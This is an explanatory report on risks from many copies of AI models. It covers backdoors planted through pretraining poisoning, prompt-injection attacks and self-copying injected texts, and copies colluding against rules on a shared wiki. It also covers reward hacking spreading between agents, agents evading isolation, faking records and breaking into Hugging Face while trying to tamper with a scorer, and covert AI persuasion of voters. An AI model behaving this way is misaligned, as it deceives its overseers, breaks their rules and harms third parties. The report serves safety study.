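Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights), adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared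 in its input.

One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size tested, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents make up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

Gibberish is fairly harmless, though, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic said at the time that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

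A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that a harmful backdoor can survive later training on clean data. They trained three small models on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choosing when a trigger appeared. Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 tries at every test request and counted a success if it ran the command at least once. With a trigger that looked like ordinary text, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once on 92.7% of requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. A more unusual trigger worked on only 10.5% of requests, even with the largest model.

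Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never ran the command. Poisoned and clean models also scored about the same on standard tests, averaging 58.5% and 58.3% at the largest model size, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have detected the fault.

This experiment used about 100 million tokens of poisoned text, more than 200 times what Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. But the backdoor still worked some of the time in the largest model when poisoned text made up only 0.0005% of the data, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount Souly and colleagues needed. Writing enough text is therefore probably not the main obstacle. As Anthropic argues, an attacker has to get the text into the data a developer uses, and the developer can then search that data and examine the finished model. Neither group tested a model anywhere near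 the size of today's leading ones. If the trend in Hu's three models continues, larger models will be more vulnerable, but three small models are weak evidence that it will.

### Hostile text that agents read

An agent that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions in them that were written by someone other than its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The attacker only has to put text where agents will find it, and needs no access to the provider or the weights.

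*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead agents built on 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including some against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

To test whether attacks made for one model work on others, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. So an attack that gets past the best defences often works on other models too, while one that beats a weak model works mostly on other weak models. The exact percentages are uncertain because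 44 is a small sample and contestants could reuse on one model a trick they had seen work on another.

Developers have since replaced these models, but attacks on one model can still work on others. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an attacking model that had learned to mislead GPT-5.6 Terra also succeeded against six other models, including the newer GPT-6 Luna.

The 0.5% success rate counts every attempt, including the failures. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already beaten a Claude or GPT model, the attacks worked again on the same model at least half the time. If 10,000 copies of a model read the same hostile web page, about 50 would follow its instructions at the 0.5% rate, but the number could be 5,000 if the attacker used a text that had already worked once on that model.

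Agents also write emails and files, so a hostile text could in principle get an agent to pass it on to other agents, much as a computer worm copies itself from machine to machine. In laboratory tests, *Mind Viruses* (2026) found messages that spread between agents on both models tested and for all four actions the messages were meant to provoke, including deleting a user's files. OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that GPT-Red, its internal attack-testing system, had also found self-copying texts. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied these texts into their own emails and files, all within a simulation. OpenAI plans to train future models to resist them.

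No attacker planned the nearest case outside the laboratory. *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site GeekPark (极客公园), retells a Reuters investigation of it. In late August 2026, two outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had made since May on DseWiki, a small German-language wiki for programmers. The agents had left notes on how to cheat at their tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. When an administrator started deleting the pages in alphabetical order, agents made backup pages, including one with a name beginning with ZZZ. OpenAI had known for some weeks but had not made it public.

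This case shows that agents in real use can leave notes for one another on a public page for months. The agents wrote the notes themselves, so the case doesn't show that an attacker's text can spread in the same way. There seems to be no public record so far of an attacker's text passing from agent to agent in ordinary use.

### Repairing every copy, and when that fails

A provider can also fix every copy overnight with a single change. OpenAI's Sunday-night correction reached people without their having to do anything, whereas the CrowdStrike update had to be repaired machine by machine. If a thousand systems each had a different fault, each would need its own repair. The ability to fix every copy at once is a strong reply to the worry about single changes, but only for faults that somebody notices. It took three days to recognise the GPT-4o update as a mistake, and a backdoor might go unnoticed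 for years.

Providers can limit the damage in advance with a staged release, which gives an update to a small share of users first. A fault that reaches 1% of users for two days affects about as many conversations as half an hour of full release. The trial has to be big enough to include the fault. If something goes wrong in 1 conversation in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 conversations will miss it completely about 90% of the time, and one of 30,000 will miss it about 5% of the time:

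0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90 and 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A provider with a billion users can easily run a trial of that size, so failures usually have other causes. OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small group and misread the result. A trial won't reveal a backdoor if its trigger never comes up. The person who changed Grok's prompt in May bypassed the process. A small trial also can't reveal harm that arises only when many copies act at once, such as thousands of agents sending freight to the same haulier. Staging an update also delays urgent security repairs.

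Rollback, or returning to the previous version, works well if that version is sound and still available. It may not help against poisoned data, since several versions of a model can share the same early training, and so the same backdoor. It can also reopen a security hole that the new version closed. It doesn't undo what the copies have already done, such as sending an email or persuading somebody to quit a job, and it doesn't reach open-weight copies on other people's machines.

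Customers can protect themselves by version pinning, which means staying on a chosen version until there is a reason to change. In the LiteLLM attack, customers who used the developers' official ready-to-run package were unharmed because it fixes the version of every component it contains. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that refuses any version released less than a set number of days ago. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both altered versions of LiteLLM.

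Pinning and cooldowns also delay good changes. PyPI warns that they can hold up urgent security fixes, which some update tools exempt from the cooldown by default. Waiting also relies on somebody else to find the problem. If every firm had waited three days in March, no machines would have crashed, and finding the problem would have depended on the researchers who scan new uploads.

Some providers let businesses pin a model too, by requesting a dated version, while people who use a chat app generally get whatever version the provider is running that day. A bank that pinned its model could test an update like the one to GPT-4o on its own customers' questions before using it on its help desk. But a pinned model keeps its old weaknesses while attackers continue to learn about them, and the provider will eventually retire it. Pinning also makes central repair less effective. If half of a provider's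 customers stay on old versions, the provider can no longer correct every copy in a few hours and has to persuade those customers to move one at a time.

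## Coordination between copies of the same model

Copies of a model can stop working at the same time, make the same mistake or receive the same bad update without taking account of one another. A more serious worry is that copies might coordinate, perhaps against the wishes of the people who run them. It can be hard to tell the difference from outside, because copies that share a habit may look as if they are following a plan.

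### Four kinds of matching behaviour

Suppose the software firm asks two copies of its model to review the same program separately, so that each can catch what the other misses. Each saves its comments to the firm's shared drive in a file called "review_notes", and both overlook the same bug. This identical behaviour follows from having the same weights and instructions, and neither copy has considered the other.

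Suppose the firm wants one combined review but forgets to say where the copies should leave their comments. If both choose a file named "review_notes" because each predicts the other will look there, they have coordinated tacitly. If the firm instead gives them a chat channel and they use it to agree on a file name, they are communicating openly, and the firm can read their messages.

Suppose a firm has two copies of a model review the same work and forbids them to read each other's comments. If the second copy opens the first one's file and repeats what it finds, that is collusion because it breaks the firm's rule. Copies can therefore collude with or without sending messages. The firm has lost its second opinion and may never find out, since two careful reviewers working separately might also have written matching reviews.

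### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling described in 1960 how people coordinate without communicating. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Two people each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. If they chose at random, they would win 1% of the time. In practice, people often settle on 1, 50 or 100. Schelling called a choice like this a focal point. It stands out to everyone, and everyone can expect it to stand out to the others.

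Strangers share focal points because they share a language and a culture. Copies of one model share far more, since the same weights determine which answers each is likely to give. If a model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, two copies that answer independently will match with probability

P(match) = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Suppose a model asked to name a city answers Tokyo 70% of the time, Paris 20% and London 10%. Two copies will match 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54% of the time without any attempt to coordinate. A model that always gave the same answer to the same question would match its copies every time, but it would also fail every time the copies needed to give different answers.

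### A test for telling coordination from correlation

Ballestero and colleagues, whose hiring example showed why firms may want their agents to differ, ran an experiment that separates habit from coordination. They asked 16 language models and 301 Americans to name things such as a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. In the first treatment, any valid answer would do. In the second, the instructions promised a reward for giving the same answer as another player, and in the third, for giving a different one. Each model answered each of the 12 questions 50 times per treatment. The figures below show how often two players gave the same answer:

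| | Any answer will do | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Ballestero and colleagues use "primary monoculture" for the similarity in the first column, where players have no incentive to match. They use "strategic monoculture" for cases where players adjust their similarity to the incentives, as both people and models did here.

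The same comparison can serve as a general test. The copies get the same task each time, and only the incentive to match or differ changes. If they match equally often regardless, the similarity was probably just correlation. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B matched 92% of the time when any answer was acceptable, 92% when matching was rewarded and 93% when differing was rewarded. Someone who saw only the result for rewarded matching might have concluded that the copies were very good at coordinating.

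Much of the average agreement between copies also comes from their tendency to give the same answers without trying to match. When matching was rewarded, copies agreed 41 percentage points more often than people did, but they were already 44 points ahead when nobody was trying to match. Three of the 16 models matched slightly less often when rewarded for it. However, the first treatment, in which nobody was trying to match, did not tell the models to think thoroughly, while the other two did. When Ballestero and colleagues repeated it with that instruction, agreement between copies fell to 45%, which makes the models' response to the reward look about twice as large.

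Habit does not easily explain some of the answers. When asked for any positive number, the models said 1 only 5.8% of the time, but when they were rewarded for matching another player, they said it 78.8% of the time. They had switched from the number they would normally give to one that the other player could work out.

Copies did much worse when they needed to differ, although they could do better. When Ballestero and colleagues had the models list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, two copies matched only 12% of the time. Telling a model that the other player was an identical copy of itself changed the results by only about two points in either direction. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use that information better.

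Aharon and colleagues found weaker results. They gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When asked to coordinate, the main group of models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham questions, where the obvious choice often depended on culture. Letting a model reason for longer didn't help. Sometimes it wrote an elaborate argument and then picked the first option, even though the researchers had shuffled the list. So copies coordinate well only when their shared habits happen to suit the problem.

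### A quiz in which copies can cheat

In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) tested whether shared habits can help copies of a model break a rule. They built a simplified version of the wiki on which OpenAI's agents had left one another notes.

Up to 128 copies of a model take a four-question quiz at the same time. Each question asks what share of workers in a US state have construction jobs, and the researchers made up the answers so that no copy could know them from training. Each copy's private notes contain two of the four answers. The copies can also write on a shared wiki, but it has no search function or list of pages, so a copy can read a page only by typing its exact title. The instructions forbid sharing answers or using anyone else's, and they never mention that the other players are copies.

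In each round, half the copies have the answer and half need it. Every copy that needs an answer counts as one chance to collude. It colludes if it reads the right answer on a page where another copy wrote it, and then gives that answer. So

collusion rate = answers taken from other copies / chances

The average rate across the five models that played at every group size rose from 17% with 2 copies to 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. With 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13% for Qwen3-32B to 93% for Gemma 3 27B. The models differed mainly in how often they posted answers. Qwen3-32B posted an answer in at most 7% of the rounds in which it had one, while the smaller Qwen3-8B posted in at least 86%.

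Larger groups would collude more even if no copy changed its behaviour. Suppose each copy with the answer has a probability q of having posted it under the title that another copy opens. If h copies have the answer and act independently, then

P(at least one has posted it there) = 1 − (1 − q)ʰ

If q is 0.2, this is 20% with one such copy and 83% with eight. Suppose half the copies that need answers look under the common title, where q is 0.2, and the other half look under titles that nobody else uses. The overall rate would then be 10% in a group of 2, about 42% in a group of 16, and 50% in a group of 128. These figures are invented, but the measured average rose in a similar way.

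Tan and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to predict each model's collusion rate in larger groups from its behaviour in pairs. For groups of 4 to 16 copies, the median error was at most 2 percentage points. A second way to test for coordination is therefore to predict what independent copies would do and look for behaviour beyond that. In groups of up to 16 copies, there was almost no collusion beyond the predicted rate.

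In games with 32 or more copies, four of the five models colluded more than predicted. For two of them, Tan and colleagues traced the difference to precedent, meaning that copies responded to what they could see others had done. Gemma copies that had read a page with 16 to 31 notes later posted their own answers 38% of the time, compared with 68% for those that had read a page with 32 to 63 notes. To test whether the page was the cause, they showed pairs of copies a page from a 64-copy game, and the share that posted answers rose from 20% to 63%.

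Copies of Qwen3-8B sometimes stopped using the wiki and guessed instead when they opened a page and found only their own note. This rarely happened in large groups, because another copy had usually written on the same page.

### Models and mixtures that collude less

In the same experiment, Tan and colleagues compared 14 models in groups of 16 and found that more capable models did not collude more, which is a reason not to assume that collusion will grow as AI improves. With the rule in place, the collusion rate fell as scores on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning rose, although this depended on four Claude models that hardly colluded. Without the rule, there was no clear trend.

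Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 rarely used the wiki and almost never colluded, whether or not the instructions forbade it. Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded when the instructions forbade it. When the researchers removed that rule, its copies settled on one page title, posted every answer they had and took answers from one another in 55% of the cases where they could. The model could therefore coordinate but obeyed the ban. A low collusion rate can mean that a model follows rules or that its copies fail to find one another, and the rate is likely to stay low only in the first case if the copies get an easier way to communicate.

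The rule against sharing lowered collusion in eight of the 14 models and made no clear difference in four. In the other two, including Gemma, collusion was higher with the rule than without it. The rule may have drawn some copies' attention to the possibility of sharing.

Mixing models also helped. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B tend to choose different page titles. Two Qwen copies pick the same title 30% of the time and two Gemma copies 64%, but a Qwen copy and a Gemma copy do so only 5.4% of the time. If you draw two copies at random from a large group that is half Qwen and half Gemma, they match with probability

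0.25 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.054 + 0.25 × 0.64 ≈ 0.26

compared with an average of 0.47 for the two models in separate groups. All 11 mixtures that Tan and colleagues tried colluded less than the weighted average of the two models alone. In a group with four copies of each, the Qwen copies colluded in 40% of chances and the Gemma copies in 50%, close to the 37% and 52% that each model reached in a group of four on its own. The eight copies behaved like two separate groups of four.

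This protection weakens as groups grow, because a mixture of 128 copies still contains 64 that share habits. It also depends on the models having different habits, and the three providers' agents in the simulated freight market had much the same habits.

The quiz makes coordination easier than in real life by giving every copy the option to write or read in every round, so copies don't have to look for a channel. It also makes coordination harder, because real wikis have search boxes and lists of pages that let agents find one another without focal points. The groups larger than 16 used only open-weight models far weaker than today's best.

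### How cheating spreads from one agent to another

The copies in the quiz help one another, but bad behavior can also spread among agents that each work for themselves. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the job properly. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. An honest agent could submit a correct program anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating agent, against its instructions, wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

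When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' submissions that showed whether each one was accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

To find out why, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only how the record described it. Nearly all copied it when the record marked it as accepted. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the decision, 68% still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the record cheated anyway. Agents seem to have treated the "accepted" label as a kind of permission, but even a rejected cheat showed them how to pass the faulty test.

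Even agents with no teammates to copy cheated more if they read one sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents who read it and worked alone, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams with an empty record and no such sentence. A firm could easily include a sentence like that in its instructions without suspecting that it could lead agents to cheat.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three more rounds, the share that cheated had reached 30% in networks where honest agents stayed silent and 12% where they posted warnings. Warnings worked much less well when the record marked a cheat as accepted. In a separate experiment with teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning in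 that case, compared with 20% when there was no label. Running hidden tests before marking anything as accepted would therefore help.

Some results were also reassuring. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The weights never changed, and the habit depended mostly on having the earlier conversation in context.

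Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This may not be true of Claude models in general. Vaid cites work by Hu, Ghahremani and others in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid tested six commercial models, but about 80% of the 20,111 agents ran on one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna. The total counts an agent several times if it worked for several rounds. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results are strong evidence that GPT-5.6 Luna copies cheats in this setting, but weaker evidence about how often cheating would start and spread in an ordinary company.

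The agents did not need a common aim for this to happen, since each one that cheated got its own program past its own test. A provider that tested the model one copy at a time would have recorded a cheating rate of 7% and had little warning of what happened in teams.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. OpenAI and two outside research groups published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The fullest account of how the agents worked together is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and records.

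OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, in which each had to break into a target program using a particular flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken in the intended way, so many agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them found a place where they could leave one another messages, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 95% of these agents ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

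The agents were mainly looking for a way to fool the program that scored the test. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers without breaking into the targets, but they expected the scorer to read the records of their work and disqualify them. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers. Instead, hundreds of them looked for ways to tamper with the scorer, the targets or their own records. METR found that about 7% of the agents' records contained faked entries.

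The attack grew out of this work. On 11 July, agents found a way into Hugging Face's systems and began searching for information about the scorer. More than 90% of the agents already active on the message board soon joined in. By early morning on 12 July, they had reached private databases. Many of their runs, including those of the main organisers, ended that morning for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

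Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these objections rarely changed what they did. METR found one agent that refused to take part. In another case, an agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and dropped the idea after a second agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. METR's search found at most six agents that considered alerting people, and none that did. One agent that carried on gave the reason "task impossible, peers doing it", which is close to what Vaid's agents wrote when they copied an accepted cheat.

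Much of this account rests on analysis by agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which read most of the 1,300 or so records because there was too much text for three people. The same model had taken part in the attack, and METR says it cannot rule out that some of the analysis was misleading. The scale of the incident and the main events are more certain than the motives, which the investigators had little time to check.

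### Shared goal, or shared task and habits?

The agents clearly coordinated. They handed out assignments, reserved shared equipment and let one another veto risky steps. They also colluded, since OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. It is less clear whether they shared a goal of their own or had only been given the same kind of task.

The best evidence for a shared goal is that some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own results because the findings would be useful to the rest. They wrote about helping their "peers" and the "collective", and METR saw no sign of free-riding. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with more time left, so the work could continue after the first agent stopped.

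But the agents that volunteered often thought they had little to lose. Many believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and one wrote that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment called off its attempt because it might spoil its own result. In METR's sample of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 gave information about the scorer or access to it as a reason, and 21 mentioned helping others. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that agents had learned to work with other agents in some of their training, so they may have treated a request on the board much like an instruction.

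Other details suggest shared habits. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July. Two days later, agents in the new test had set up another, and about five hours after that a different agent started the main board without knowing about the first one in that test. Two agents also seem to have invented private mailboxes independently. Similar agents with similar problems kept arriving at the same solutions, as one would expect from the findings of Ballestero's and Tan's groups.

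The agents most likely worked together because they had the same task, faced the same obstacle and had been trained to cooperate readily, with each new success drawing in more of them. There is no good evidence that they had a goal they would have kept if given a different task. However, METR did not investigate whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whatever the explanation.

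An experiment could separate these explanations better than the records can. Researchers could give some agents a task with an honest solution and others an impossible one, let them communicate in a sealed environment, and see whether those with nothing to gain still joined in. They could also arrange for helping to hurt an agent that still had a good chance of passing. If agents kept helping under those conditions, a shared task would not be enough to explain it.

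## Influence over many people at once

Copies of an AI system can influence millions of people without coordinating, because each copy only has to treat its own user the way the other copies treat theirs. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, by contrast, had to find one another and divide up the work.

Influence is any change a system causes in what people believe, feel or do, whether or not anybody intended it. Persuasion is an open attempt to change someone's mind with reasons or appeals that the person can recognise and weigh. Manipulation gets around a person's judgement, for instance by hiding the attempt, inventing facts or playing on a fear. The bank's help desk is persuading customers if it openly recommends the bank's own savings account and gives reasons. It is manipulating them if the bank has told the model to steer them towards the account while sounding neutral, even if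 every sentence is true. A model that mentions one famous bank more often than others just because its training text did also influences customers, though nobody intended it.

Researchers worry that an assistant may have the same slant for all its users, that one operator may run many accounts that pose as different people, and that people may drift towards the same opinions because they all consult similar models. The evidence is far better for the first concern than for the other two.

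### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on persuasion by AI. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues with adults in the UK. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The paper's total of 76,977 participants is the sum of three studies (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812). Anyone who joined more than one is counted more than once, so the number of different people may be lower.

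On average, a conversation moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's side, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. Conversation changed opinion more than a written message from the same model did, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept 36% to 42% of the original change.

Voters' views of candidates are harder to move. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe a companion study by Lin and others in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2–3 points out of 100, and about a third of that remained a month later. Polskie Radio reports that the initial rise was around four times the effect of campaign videos in earlier American elections. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, and reached double digits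 in Massachusetts on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. People presumably knew much less about that proposal than about Trump.

All these participants had agreed to take part in a study, and those in the voter experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. Outside experts quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also say that the British participants were paid, so their attention may not resemble a voter's.

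### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg's team also compared the things that might make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
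| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.5 |

The small effect of personalisation is surprising, since people have worried for years about messages tailored to each voter. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. If anything, this makes a uniform slant more worrying, because a company that gave every user the same argument would lose little persuasive power by not tailoring it.

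Another inexpensive way to make a system more persuasive is to have it write at least a dozen possible replies and have a second model pick the one it predicts will shift the person's view most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o from the previous year. An operator therefore doesn't need a leading company's model, and the leading companies' safeguards won't stop an operator who uses a different one.

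The persuasive methods made the models less accurate. Across all conditions, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts, the share fell to 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations moved people by 15.9 points and produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. But telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, from AISI, the UK institute that led the research, suggests that a model making many claims eventually runs out of reliable ones.

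Newer models are more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with amateurs, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had outperformed them didn't close the gap.

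The AI's advantage over the coached debaters vanished when the researchers held it to about the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. The limits also cut its claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Listeners' sense that a partner had lied had almost no relation to how many of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

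Given this result, a provider could in principle defend against such influence by limiting how much an assistant writes on political subjects, but this would also make the assistant less useful to someone who wants a full answer. Labelling messages as AI-written seems less promising, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that such labels have not been found to make messages less persuasive.

### From one conversation to a whole population

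The effect on a population depends on how far a conversation moves people, how many people have one, and how much of the change lasts:

average change = shift × share reached × share retained

Suppose an assistant argues one side of an issue with 5% of voters a month before a vote. With a shift of 9 points, of which 40% lasts, the average change is

9 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.18 points

on the 100-point scale. The result depends heavily on what goes in:

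| Case | Shift | Share reached | Share retained | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A policy issue, a month before the vote | 9 | 5% | 40% | 0.18 |
| The same issue, ten months before | 9 | 5% | 14% | 0.06 |
| A choice between candidates | 2.5 | 5% | 33% | 0.04 |
| A model built to persuade, with a wide reach | 16 | 20% | 40% | 1.28 |

The shares reached are invented. The 14% comes from the contest with the debaters, where the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. By then, the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

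The true change could easily be lower, because experimenters pay people to read long replies that a voter at home may skim or close. Also, if another company's assistant argues the opposite side, their effects will partly cancel out.

Influence could also be greater because people may talk for years to an assistant they trust. The same model may also write the summary above their search results, draft their emails and answer their questions, so a political slant could reach people who never bring up politics in a chat.

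The formula also covers only opinions, and politics depends on what people do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a short conversation raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Supplying facts about the issue changed opinions most but was the least effective of eight approaches at getting signatures. The increase in signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among those who had not. A model could therefore get one side's supporters to act while barely changing the average opinion.

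### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment in which the researchers built their own assistant, with web search, voice and image features, and recruited American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they divided 3,160 people into three groups. They secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had a normal assistant, and one of these also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

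Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.49. A five-point scale has four steps, so these shifts equal about 1 and 12 points out of 100. The 12-point shift is similar to those in the earlier experiments, which suggests that these voters were not unusually hard to persuade. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden argument would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point (with a margin of error that includes zero) and the open conversation by 21.

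The assistant had trouble finding chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks it had done so with only a third of the group, although the researchers were paying people to hold at least ten conversations a week. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, which raised the figure to 60%. Participants the assistant argued towards basic income had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned the policy, and those it argued away from it had 1.8. If these conversations had been spread at random, about 95% of the first group and 83% of the second would have had at least one. Only 65% and 56% did, so a minority of people heard about basic income repeatedly.

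The same thing probably happens with elections. By Anthropic's figures, which Velez and colleagues cite, only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting. That is less rare than it sounds. A person who has 80 conversations in eight weeks would have a chance of

1 − 0.9949⁸⁰ ≈ 34%

of at least one about the election, if such conversations were spread evenly. They aren't, and the people who have most of them are likely to be the politically engaged, whose minds are hardest to change.

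Reach explains only part of the gap. Even after Velez and colleagues adjusted for who had received the hidden arguments, those arguments had less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical hidden mention of basic income was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The formula above therefore needs another term for the strength of the exposure, which is lower for a passing remark than for a debate.

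Repeated contact didn't make the assistant much more persuasive either. The effect did not clearly grow from week to week, and people whose habits gave the assistant more chances to persuade them were no more persuaded. Those who trusted the assistant were persuaded somewhat more, but chance could explain the difference. Since "more chances" meant roughly two persuasive conversations instead of one, these results are limited evidence about repetition and little evidence about five years of daily use.

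The experiment also gives a rough way to turn scale points into votes. If 12 points on the scale correspond to 21 percentage points of support, then 0.18 points correspond to about 0.3 percentage points, or some 30,000 votes in an electorate of 10 million. That could decide a close referendum. This estimate is probably too high for most elections, because few Americans have firm views on basic income.

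Velez and colleagues argue that a company faces a dilemma because gentle persuasion does little and stronger persuasion is easier to notice. In their study, participants who used the slanted assistant rated it as slightly more biased and said they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But the differences were only about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and these participants trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. I would not expect a company to lose many customers over a slant this mild.

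The experiment used one instruction about one policy. A provider could instead train a slant into a model, or have the model favor some news sources over others. Nobody has tested either over months of ordinary use. A slant across many subjects might have a larger total effect, though it would also leave more evidence.

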